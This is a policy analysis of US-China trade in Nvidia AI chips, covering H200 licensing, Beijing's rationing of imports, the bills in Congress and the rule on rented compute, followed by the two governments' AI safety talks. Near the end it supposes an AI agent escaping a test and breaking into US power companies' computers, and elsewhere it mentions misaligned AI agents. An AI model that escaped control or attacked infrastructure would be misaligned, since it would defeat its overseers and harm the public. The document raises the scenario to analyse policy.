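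Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further, arguing that the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". (A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely.) The post was partly for readers in Washington, where some policymakers wanted to require such controls. Nvidia could hardly promise Chinese customers chips without them while the US government was considering making them compulsory.

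A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. China opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them. A Chinese company considering the H20 in August 2025 had reason to worry that it might soon have to replace any chips it bought.

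### From discouragement to a ban

Chinese authorities were already sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by either state enterprises or private companies. This left private companies some room to buy the chip for ordinary commercial use.

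Beijing became stricter in September. The Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed it to stay within the US limits, so it needed no export licence. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

This sharply reduced sales. In July 2025 Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC because Chinese demand was too strong to meet from stock, according to a Reuters report cited by DW. It then earned only roughly $60 million under the August licences, equivalent to about 5,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 each.

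### How Beijing rationed the H200

China resisted the H200 too, although it was a far better chip. In mid-January 2026, as the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country. Licensed buyers had still received no H200s by the Beijing summit in May.

The policy softened in July. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that the permission was for training. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, and it might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

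Deliveries were still negligible in the middle of that month, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first sizeable batches arrived in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

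American licences allowed each of the two companies up to 100,000 H200s, by the Financial Times' count. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of these chips outside the mainland, to help domestic chipmakers grow, and told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. This let the companies use their American allowances, but Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity for so many chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

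By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. The table shows how much less companies received than they wanted.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requests to BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
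| BIS approvals in the same period (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
| H200s that Beijing might allow in, as of July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |

Beijing planned to admit less than a quarter of the H200s that BIS had approved, so by the summer Chinese import policy limited sales more than American export policy did.

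### Sales in the autumn and the halt in November

Nvidia sold a substantial number of chips once Beijing relaxed its restrictions. Its licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were $2.4 billion, or about 80,000 chips if each cost about $30,000, which is only a guess. At that price, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of it. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers.

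Nvidia announced a halt to its AI chip sales to China on 17 November, although it still had American approval for the exports (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

Beijing's restrictions are one plausible reason, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while 600,000 were waiting at the border. But Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington, where rushing chips to China could have looked bad.

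Huang's return on 23 November did not restart the shipments. China's state-backed Global Times warned readers not to take his return as a sign that Washington would ease its restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). When he testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, members of both parties questioned him about smuggling (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia is unlikely to see this as a good time to resume sales.

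### How badly companies wanted the chips

Weak demand can't explain the low sales. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000. That was about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

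These are asking prices from a single source, and buyers may not have paid them. For firmer evidence from a public purchase, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a procurement notice on 21 October listed two H200 cards for a university at 437,350 yuan each. A year earlier, an eight-chip server had cost about 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan per chip including the rest of the server. The university's price was about 75 per cent higher for the cards alone.

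Chinese companies were also ordering weaker chips in large numbers. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US limits and had a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Liu reports in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that several Chinese customers had also ordered an unreleased chip that Nvidia was tailoring to their market.

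Other companies rented access to chips abroad that they could not import. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. On 19 November a new US rule began requiring a licence for overseas data centres that provide Chinese clients with significant amounts of compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that losing access "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans.

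### Domestic chips and the fear of dependence

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants a market for Chinese chips, which closely fits the details of the rationing. Officials asked companies to justify choosing Nvidia over a Chinese supplier, and they reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Inference is easier to move to Chinese hardware and creates steady demand for it. Even a small ration helps a company develop models. Ten thousand H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a 90-day training run, assuming they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed. Analysts told Feng that the July easing was meant to relieve a training bottleneck while domestic chipmakers caught up.

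One objection is that imported H200s do not take sales from Chinese chipmakers, which already have more customers than they can serve. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Kok and colleagues. Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025.

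Importing Nvidia chips now could reduce future sales of Chinese ones. Developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA have to rewrite parts of it to use Huawei's chips, and they have little reason to do so if Nvidia can supply them indefinitely. Chipmakers planning a factory also need to know that they will have customers in several years. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse chip shortage now so that developers and manufacturers keep investing in Chinese hardware.

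The history of the H20 helps explain that choice. The United States had already cut off supply of the chip once, and Lutnick had spoken openly of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after he and Bessent played down its quality and presented the sales as a way to limit Huawei's growth. Such remarks from US cabinet members gave Beijing reason to hesitate to let Chinese companies rely on the chip.

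The new US rule of November 2026 will have strengthened this fear. Chinese companies relied on overseas data centres for nearly a third of their compute, and the US restricted that supply within days of announcing the rule. The restriction makes H200s more useful to China in the short run, but it also helps the case of officials who argue against depending on them.

### Distrust, bargaining and licence terms

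Chinese officials may sincerely distrust Nvidia's hardware. American lawmakers were trying to have tracking built into it, and few governments would want a rival's chips in their military or intelligence systems. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice. Distrust explains why the August 2025 guidance was strictest for government work.

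Fear of back doors does not explain well how Beijing treated private companies. If Beijing believed that the United States could shut down Nvidia chips at will, it would be odd to let ByteDance and Tencent train their most important models on them. The regulator also published no evidence against the H20. Huang said in August 2025 that China had asked about back doors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none, according to 德正 (2025). The concern was probably both real and convenient, because it let Beijing discourage purchases without admitting that it was protecting Huawei.

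Another possibility is that Beijing was holding out for better chips. Refusing the H20 turned out well for China, since Trump offered the much stronger H200 four months after the first notices went out. Huang was already asking Washington in August 2025 to allow a more powerful successor based on Blackwell. Chinese officials could have noticed that each American offer was better than the last.

If Beijing's aim was to get a better chip, though, it should have bought the H200 eagerly when it became available. Instead, it kept most H200s out for at least ten months, and no report describes it demanding Blackwell in return for opening the market. Geopolitechs notes that China's Commerce Ministry had even denied that the United States released the H20 at China's request. The denial isn't conclusive, since eager buyers pay more and China would have had reason to hide any interest. Still, better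 chips were more likely a side benefit of the policy than the reason for it.

The American licence terms gave Beijing a further reason to object, because they pass information about Chinese companies' customers to the US government. But the terms can't be the main cause of Beijing's policy, because it had discouraged purchases of the H20 before they existed and it also blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, which needed no licence.

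### What an offer of chips is worth

Chinese companies and the Chinese government value American chips very differently. Street prices suggest that Tencent would pay a lot for another 10,000 H200s. Beijing has to weigh the same chips against its plans for domestic industry. Beyond some number, it would rather not have more, so Washington can't expect a concession in return for them.

Suppose Beijing will admit at most 200,000 H200s. If the United States raises the number it licenses from 880,000 to 2 million, China imports no more than before, so it has no reason to offer anything in return. A threat to withdraw licences is also weak unless it would leave fewer than 200,000. Below that number, each lost licence deprives China of a chip it had meant to use, which gives Washington some leverage again.

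Beijing sets the limit and can change it. The loss of overseas compute could persuade officials to let in many more chips, and an analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that he expected delays to Chinese models to worsen in the coming months. Such a shortage would make an American offer worth more. However, Beijing could first admit the H200s in Hong Kong, which are already licensed and outside the United States, if Nvidia agreed to deliver them. That stockpile makes China less dependent on Washington's next offer.

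Beijing would probably value a credible promise of chip sales for several years more than a larger allowance for one year, because its main fear is that the United States will cut off the supply again. It might value access to chipmaking equipment even more, since SMIC has nearly run out of capacity. Both would be much harder for Washington to grant. A president can reverse a licensing policy within days, so any promise of lasting supply is hard to believe, and equipment would help China escape the controls altogether.

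How much a safety condition could achieve depends on how many chips Beijing wants on the terms offered. ByteDance or Alibaba might readily agree to test models for dangerous abilities in return for more H200s, but the National Development and Reform Commission could still refuse the import. A condition that let American officials see into Chinese AI development would give it one more reason to do so.

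## The dispute in Washington over selling the chips

Beijing decided how many H200s entered China in 2026, but American politicians and analysts were still arguing over whether the United States should have offered the chip. Much of the dispute is about quantity, because a few thousand AI chips make little difference to the balance between the two countries, while a few million could give China almost as much new compute as the United States.

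### How much compute the H200 added

Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 296 trillion for the H20. Multiplying the H200's figure by the 8-bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's and 3.3 times the main threshold that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in 2023. The difference in memory bandwidth is much smaller, with 4,800 gigabytes a second for the H200 and about 4,000 for the H20.

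The H200 improves on the H20 mainly in training. A training run that takes a month on a cluster of H200s would take six to seven months on the same number of H20s, if both chips ran at the same share of their peak speed. The H200 is only about 20 per cent faster at generating an answer for a single user, where memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

Some published comparisons give other ratios. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200's performance at 13 times the H20's. It uses a figure of 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H200, which assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because the weights are zero. The H20 figure is calculated without that shortcut, and BIS leaves it out of its formula. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* puts the ratio at almost 6, perhaps because it counts only the increase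 in speed, since a chip 6.7 times as fast as another is 5.7 times faster.

### What large sales would do to the American lead

The Institute for Progress estimated how much AI compute each country would gain from chips made in 2026. The United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China if there were no exports to China and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 exports were unrestricted.

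The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how many H200s Chinese companies would buy. They also depend on which number format developers use. Blackwell chips can process 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, while Hopper chips such as the H200 get no such speedup. If developers switch to 4-bit arithmetic, American data centres full of Blackwell chips benefit and the American lead is larger.

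Sales have such a large effect because China makes few advanced chips of its own. For example, if Chinese factories add 1 unit of compute in a year and the United States adds 21, Chinese purchases of H200s worth 2 units would cut the American lead from 21 times to 7 times. Another 2 units would have a smaller effect, cutting it to about 4 times.

BIS did not allow unrestricted sales. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit up to 1 million chips. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites a similar figure and puts a million H200s at more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. That would more than triple China's supply. Dividing the 21-to-49 range by three gives a lead of roughly 7 to 16 times, although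 the two organisations may count Chinese chips differently.

These ratios cover a single year's chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The H200 sales can't have changed that ratio much yet, because most of the licensed chips had not reached mainland China by November.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and the officials who approved the sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to run. If they optimise those models for Huawei's chips, people in other countries who adopt the models have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. This is roughly what Bessent meant by a "digital Belt and Road". Chinese developers do seem to rely heavily on Nvidia's software, since the company still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market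 in 2025, after three years of export controls.

But the same software runs on Nvidia's weaker chips, including the graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered by the million in 2026. Keeping developers on American technology is a reason to sell them some Nvidia chip, but not much of a reason to sell them one as powerful as the H200.

Supporters also argue that sales to China pay for American research. Nvidia forecast that the H20 ban would cut its revenue in one quarter of 2025 by about 15 per cent. TechInsights estimated that Chinese demand for the H200 would be worth $40 billion to $50 billion without constraints.

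Whether that money is extra depends on Nvidia's supply. If TSMC has spare capacity, a sale to China adds to Nvidia's revenue without taking chips from American customers. If it doesn't, Nvidia could have used the same capacity to supply somebody else, and the gain is only the difference in profit. TechInsights expected Chinese orders to compete with those of existing customers, and thought Nvidia might raise prices enough to cover the government's 25 per cent charge. Nvidia later reported that it had been unable to pass the charge on.

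Sacks's subtler argument is that an American ban guarantees Huawei customers, because it leaves Chinese companies with nowhere else to buy chips. Those customers give Huawei money to design its next chip, and it learns from the faults they find. This would be a good argument if Washington controlled access to the Chinese market, but Beijing rationed the H200 after the United States had approved it, and Chinese factories were already selling every advanced chip they could make.

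Some opponents of new controls worry mainly about the American chip industry. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to keep chip restrictions out of the annual defence bill for that reason (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

### The case against selling

Opponents of the sales think a lead in compute grows if the United States protects it. Phillips-Robins (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes how a country with more chips can offer better AI products, which earn more revenue, which pays for more research and chips. Much of the benefit comes from experiments that the public never sees. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research, not for training or running its public models. A Chinese company with plenty of H200s could try many more ideas before committing to a large training run.

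Some evidence suggests that the shortage is holding Chinese developers back. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Chip controls are only part of the explanation. Chinese hardware and its software are still maturing, and American companies have cracked down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have adapted to the shortage by concentrating on models that need less compute.

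The military argument has been the official reason for the controls since 2022, and the Trump administration has repeated it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that foreign powers could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The bureau published it ten months after opening the way for H200 sales to China.

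This is a better argument for checking who gets the chips than for limiting how many China buys. A military laboratory may need only a few thousand chips, and it could use Chinese ones or divert American ones from a civilian company. A smaller quota would make diversion more costly, because commercial buyers would compete for every chip, but wouldn't prevent it. Quantity matters more if the worry is that China's most capable general models will have military uses, since training those models takes a lot of compute.

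Opponents' remaining argument is that American customers need the chips. A Blackwell B200 uses about twice as much silicon as an H200, so TSMC could use the silicon needed for a million H200s to make roughly 500,000 B200s on closely related production lines. The capacity used to make existing H200s can't be recovered. Nvidia could still sell those chips to American companies, although many would prefer a newer model. The argument is therefore stronger against making new chips for China than against selling old stock.

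The evidence from 2025 and 2026 better supports the opponents of the sales. The sales would have narrowed the American lead, while the benefits that supporters promised depended on Beijing letting Nvidia compete. The disagreement about AI risk is harder to settle.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

People who worry about losing control of advanced AI often value an American lead because developers who are well ahead can delay a model that behaves dangerously, or test it for longer, without China overtaking them.

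Parrack makes this case in detail, writing after a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents. American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, which by itself would not leave much room for a slowdown. But AI systems are doing more and more AI research, so compute increasingly determines its speed. A country with nine times the compute can run many more automated researchers and experiments in parallel, so it could slow down for a while and then move faster than its rival. It could also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

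Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one national advantage equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China's developers together. If chip sales reduced that advantage to five to one, each company would only match a pooled Chinese project. Selling large numbers of chips would therefore make an American slowdown riskier, even if the United States as a whole stayed far ahead.

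*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also concludes that the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead. It adds that the United States would need to make a serious effort to secure restraint from China in return.

A lead over China lets American AI developers be more cautious with less risk of falling behind, but it doesn't ensure that they will be. They also compete with each other, so a company that no longer fears its Chinese rivals may still rush to beat a rival in California. The safety benefit of denying chips to China therefore depends on whether American companies or their government choose to use the extra time to proceed more carefully.

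The opposing view is that denying China the chips makes the AI race more dangerous. Chinese leaders who expect a permanent ban have strong reason to treat AI hardware as a national emergency and spend whatever it takes to replace American chips. If they succeed, the United States loses all influence over Chinese compute. Meanwhile, a developer that is behind and short of chips may be tempted to cut back on safety tests, which use compute but bring in no revenue.

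The weak point of this view is its remedy, since China kept building its own industry when the United States offered it the H20 and again when it offered the H200. Supporters of engagement can fairly reply that Washington never offered a steady supply. It had banned the H20 three months before promising to release it, and cabinet members then described the sales as a way to keep China dependent. Chinese leaders might respond differently to an offer they could rely on, but nothing in 2025 or 2026 tested that.

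The disagreement has become more urgent as AI research speeds up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, central to the debate over American technology controls. If this process has begun, a lead in compute could become a lead in capability within months, which makes the compute lead more valuable to keep and more alarming to the country that lacks it.

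### How the United States can withdraw an offer

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. So a Chinese company that plans a data centre around 50,000 H200s can't be sure of getting them all, even if Nvidia has a licence to export them. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology expected the new policy to let China plan further ahead. By November Nvidia had stopped its shipments, and officials had restricted the overseas data centres that Chinese companies used as an alternative.

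Revoking a licence only affects chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered. A chip already in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years, so the United States loses a little leverage with every shipment. Revocation probably wouldn't affect the 600,000 or so H200s in Hong Kong either. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so those exports are already complete.

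Because a licensing policy is easy to change in either direction, members of Congress who oppose the sales have tried to write limits into law.

### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. A weaker form of the idea appears in the H200 rule, which requires Nvidia to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

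Sponsors like to attach such measures to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes it every year. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three more export control measures to the next act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

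The table shows where the main bills stood on 4 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips | Congress omitted it from the 2025 defence law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign companies rent | The House passed it in January 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
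| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to barred destinations | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Congress expected to publish the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

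The AI Overwatch Act would change the bargaining most. Trump has raised the possibility of selling China a weakened Blackwell chip, and the bill would rule out sales of chips of that class for a year and a half. Chinese officials could no longer hope to get one by waiting, which might make the H200 more attractive to them. American negotiators would also have less to offer, though BIS could still license the H200 case by case.

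The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose among several methods, including regular inspections and location checks. A location check can work by timing a signal to the chip and back, because the signal can travel only so far in that time.

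In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, spotted a weakness in the bill's wording, which refers to "periodic" inspections, not random ones. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can put the right number of chips back on the shelves. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason. Rehman also thought a year was too long to wait, given how fast AI is developing.

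Like the conditions on the H200, these are security measures and would not make the models trained on the chips any safer.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that Nvidia was barred from selling them. Export controls covered the delivery of chips to China, but not the remote use of chips in Malaysia from Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also have rented chips in the United States, but they probably preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect data on US soil.

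Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes how one Chinese company, INF Tech, used 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In total, Chinese companies rented foreign computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews. The H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200, so Chinese companies were already renting about as much processing power as the H200 rule would let them buy.

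The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate did not pass it. BIS instead issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule covers exports and transfers of the chips rather than the rental itself. It requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts serving such customers.

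The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million. In H200s, that is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they would come to about seven times the limit. A company can't avoid the limit just by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres linked to work as one.

The threshold is low compared with what BIS has approved for direct sale. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to provide Tencent with the computing power of 800 H200s, although BIS had approved 150,000 of the chips for Tencent to buy. The two policies are not strictly contradictory, since officials can consider each application separately under both, and H200 buyers have to accept conditions. But it is hard to see why rented chips are the greater danger, since a government can stop a rental within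 days but can't take back a chip it has sold.

The rule has other important provisions:

- Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
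- Data centres may go on supplying compute for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users.
- BIS formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police. ByteDance could rent chips to recommend videos and use some of the chips to train a language model at night, and the data centre's owner might not be able to tell. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over how BIS will add up linked data centres, and calls some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable.

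BIS published the rule, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury does not normally write export controls. Bessent, who runs it, is also the lead negotiator with China, so he is now involved in both the trade truce and the chip rules.

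A smuggling case had set Bessent against Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes BIS. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments responded that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. If Lutnick did delay for that reason, the trade truce had begun to affect how the United States enforced its existing controls as well as which chips it agreed to sell.

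Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Huang denies that the executive is a Chinese intelligence asset and says Nvidia complied with export controls.

### China's reply

BIS released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. China complained that the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. On 17 November, its Commerce Ministry warned it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

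The published terms of the truces do not mention rented chips, so the complaint must rest on something the leaders said in private or on a general promise to avoid new restrictions. China had some reason to expect restraint, because the United States had suspended the affiliates rule in Busan after China retaliated against it, and the new rule also extends existing controls to companies that had been able to get around them. China still extended its pause on the minerals ban a week after its warning.

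The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, before the data centres' 17 February deadline to get their licences. BIS reviews those applications case by case, so American negotiators could strike another bargain by offering to approve some of them in return for a longer truce. Rhodium Group expects the United States to end up somewhere between that kind of deal-making and strict enforcement.

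## AI safety talks held apart from the chip question

While Washington argued over how many chips to sell, American and Chinese officials began to discuss the dangers of AI. In 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. American officials kept export controls out of these talks, although some of the same people negotiated both.

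### Official contacts before 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. It was held once, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so talk drifted into politics and trade. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, and neither government made its policy depend on the other's. There were no official AI talks in 2025. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial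 intelligence talks in September* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and set up a programme to help selected organisations, none of them Chinese, secure their systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

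Criminals could use a model that finds such flaws to attack either country. But the episode also showed China that the United States could withhold models as well as chips. In June the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the newest Mythos to approved American users.

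### Guardrails in Beijing

As he left Beijing on 15 May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and "possibly working together" on them. He described them as "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had not publicly agreed on what the guardrails would cover, and they signed nothing. Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which would include terrorists and criminal groups.

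The White House left AI out of its fact sheet on the summit. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* the following week.

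Status may explain part of the difference. Guo called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", and an official dialogue between them supports that description. Trump had less to gain from the dialogue at home, where he was telling voters that America was winning.

### The incident channel

The United States proposed a channel. On 20 September Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty.

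Beijing did not respond in public at first. Li said the talks had been "not bad". The state news agency's account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), confirmed that AI was among the subjects but did not address the American proposal.

Six days later, after Xi's visit to the White House, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in their English reports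 two months later, so either China understood the promise differently or did not take it very seriously.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and starts breaking into American power companies' computers. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government. A prompt warning from Beijing would give them another explanation, and perhaps technical details to help them stop the agent.

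For that to work, Chinese officials would first have to hear about the escape from the company, then know whether it was serious enough to report, whom to call and what the Americans would do with the information. None of this was publicly clear by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has described a penalty for staying silent, so the commitment is at most political.

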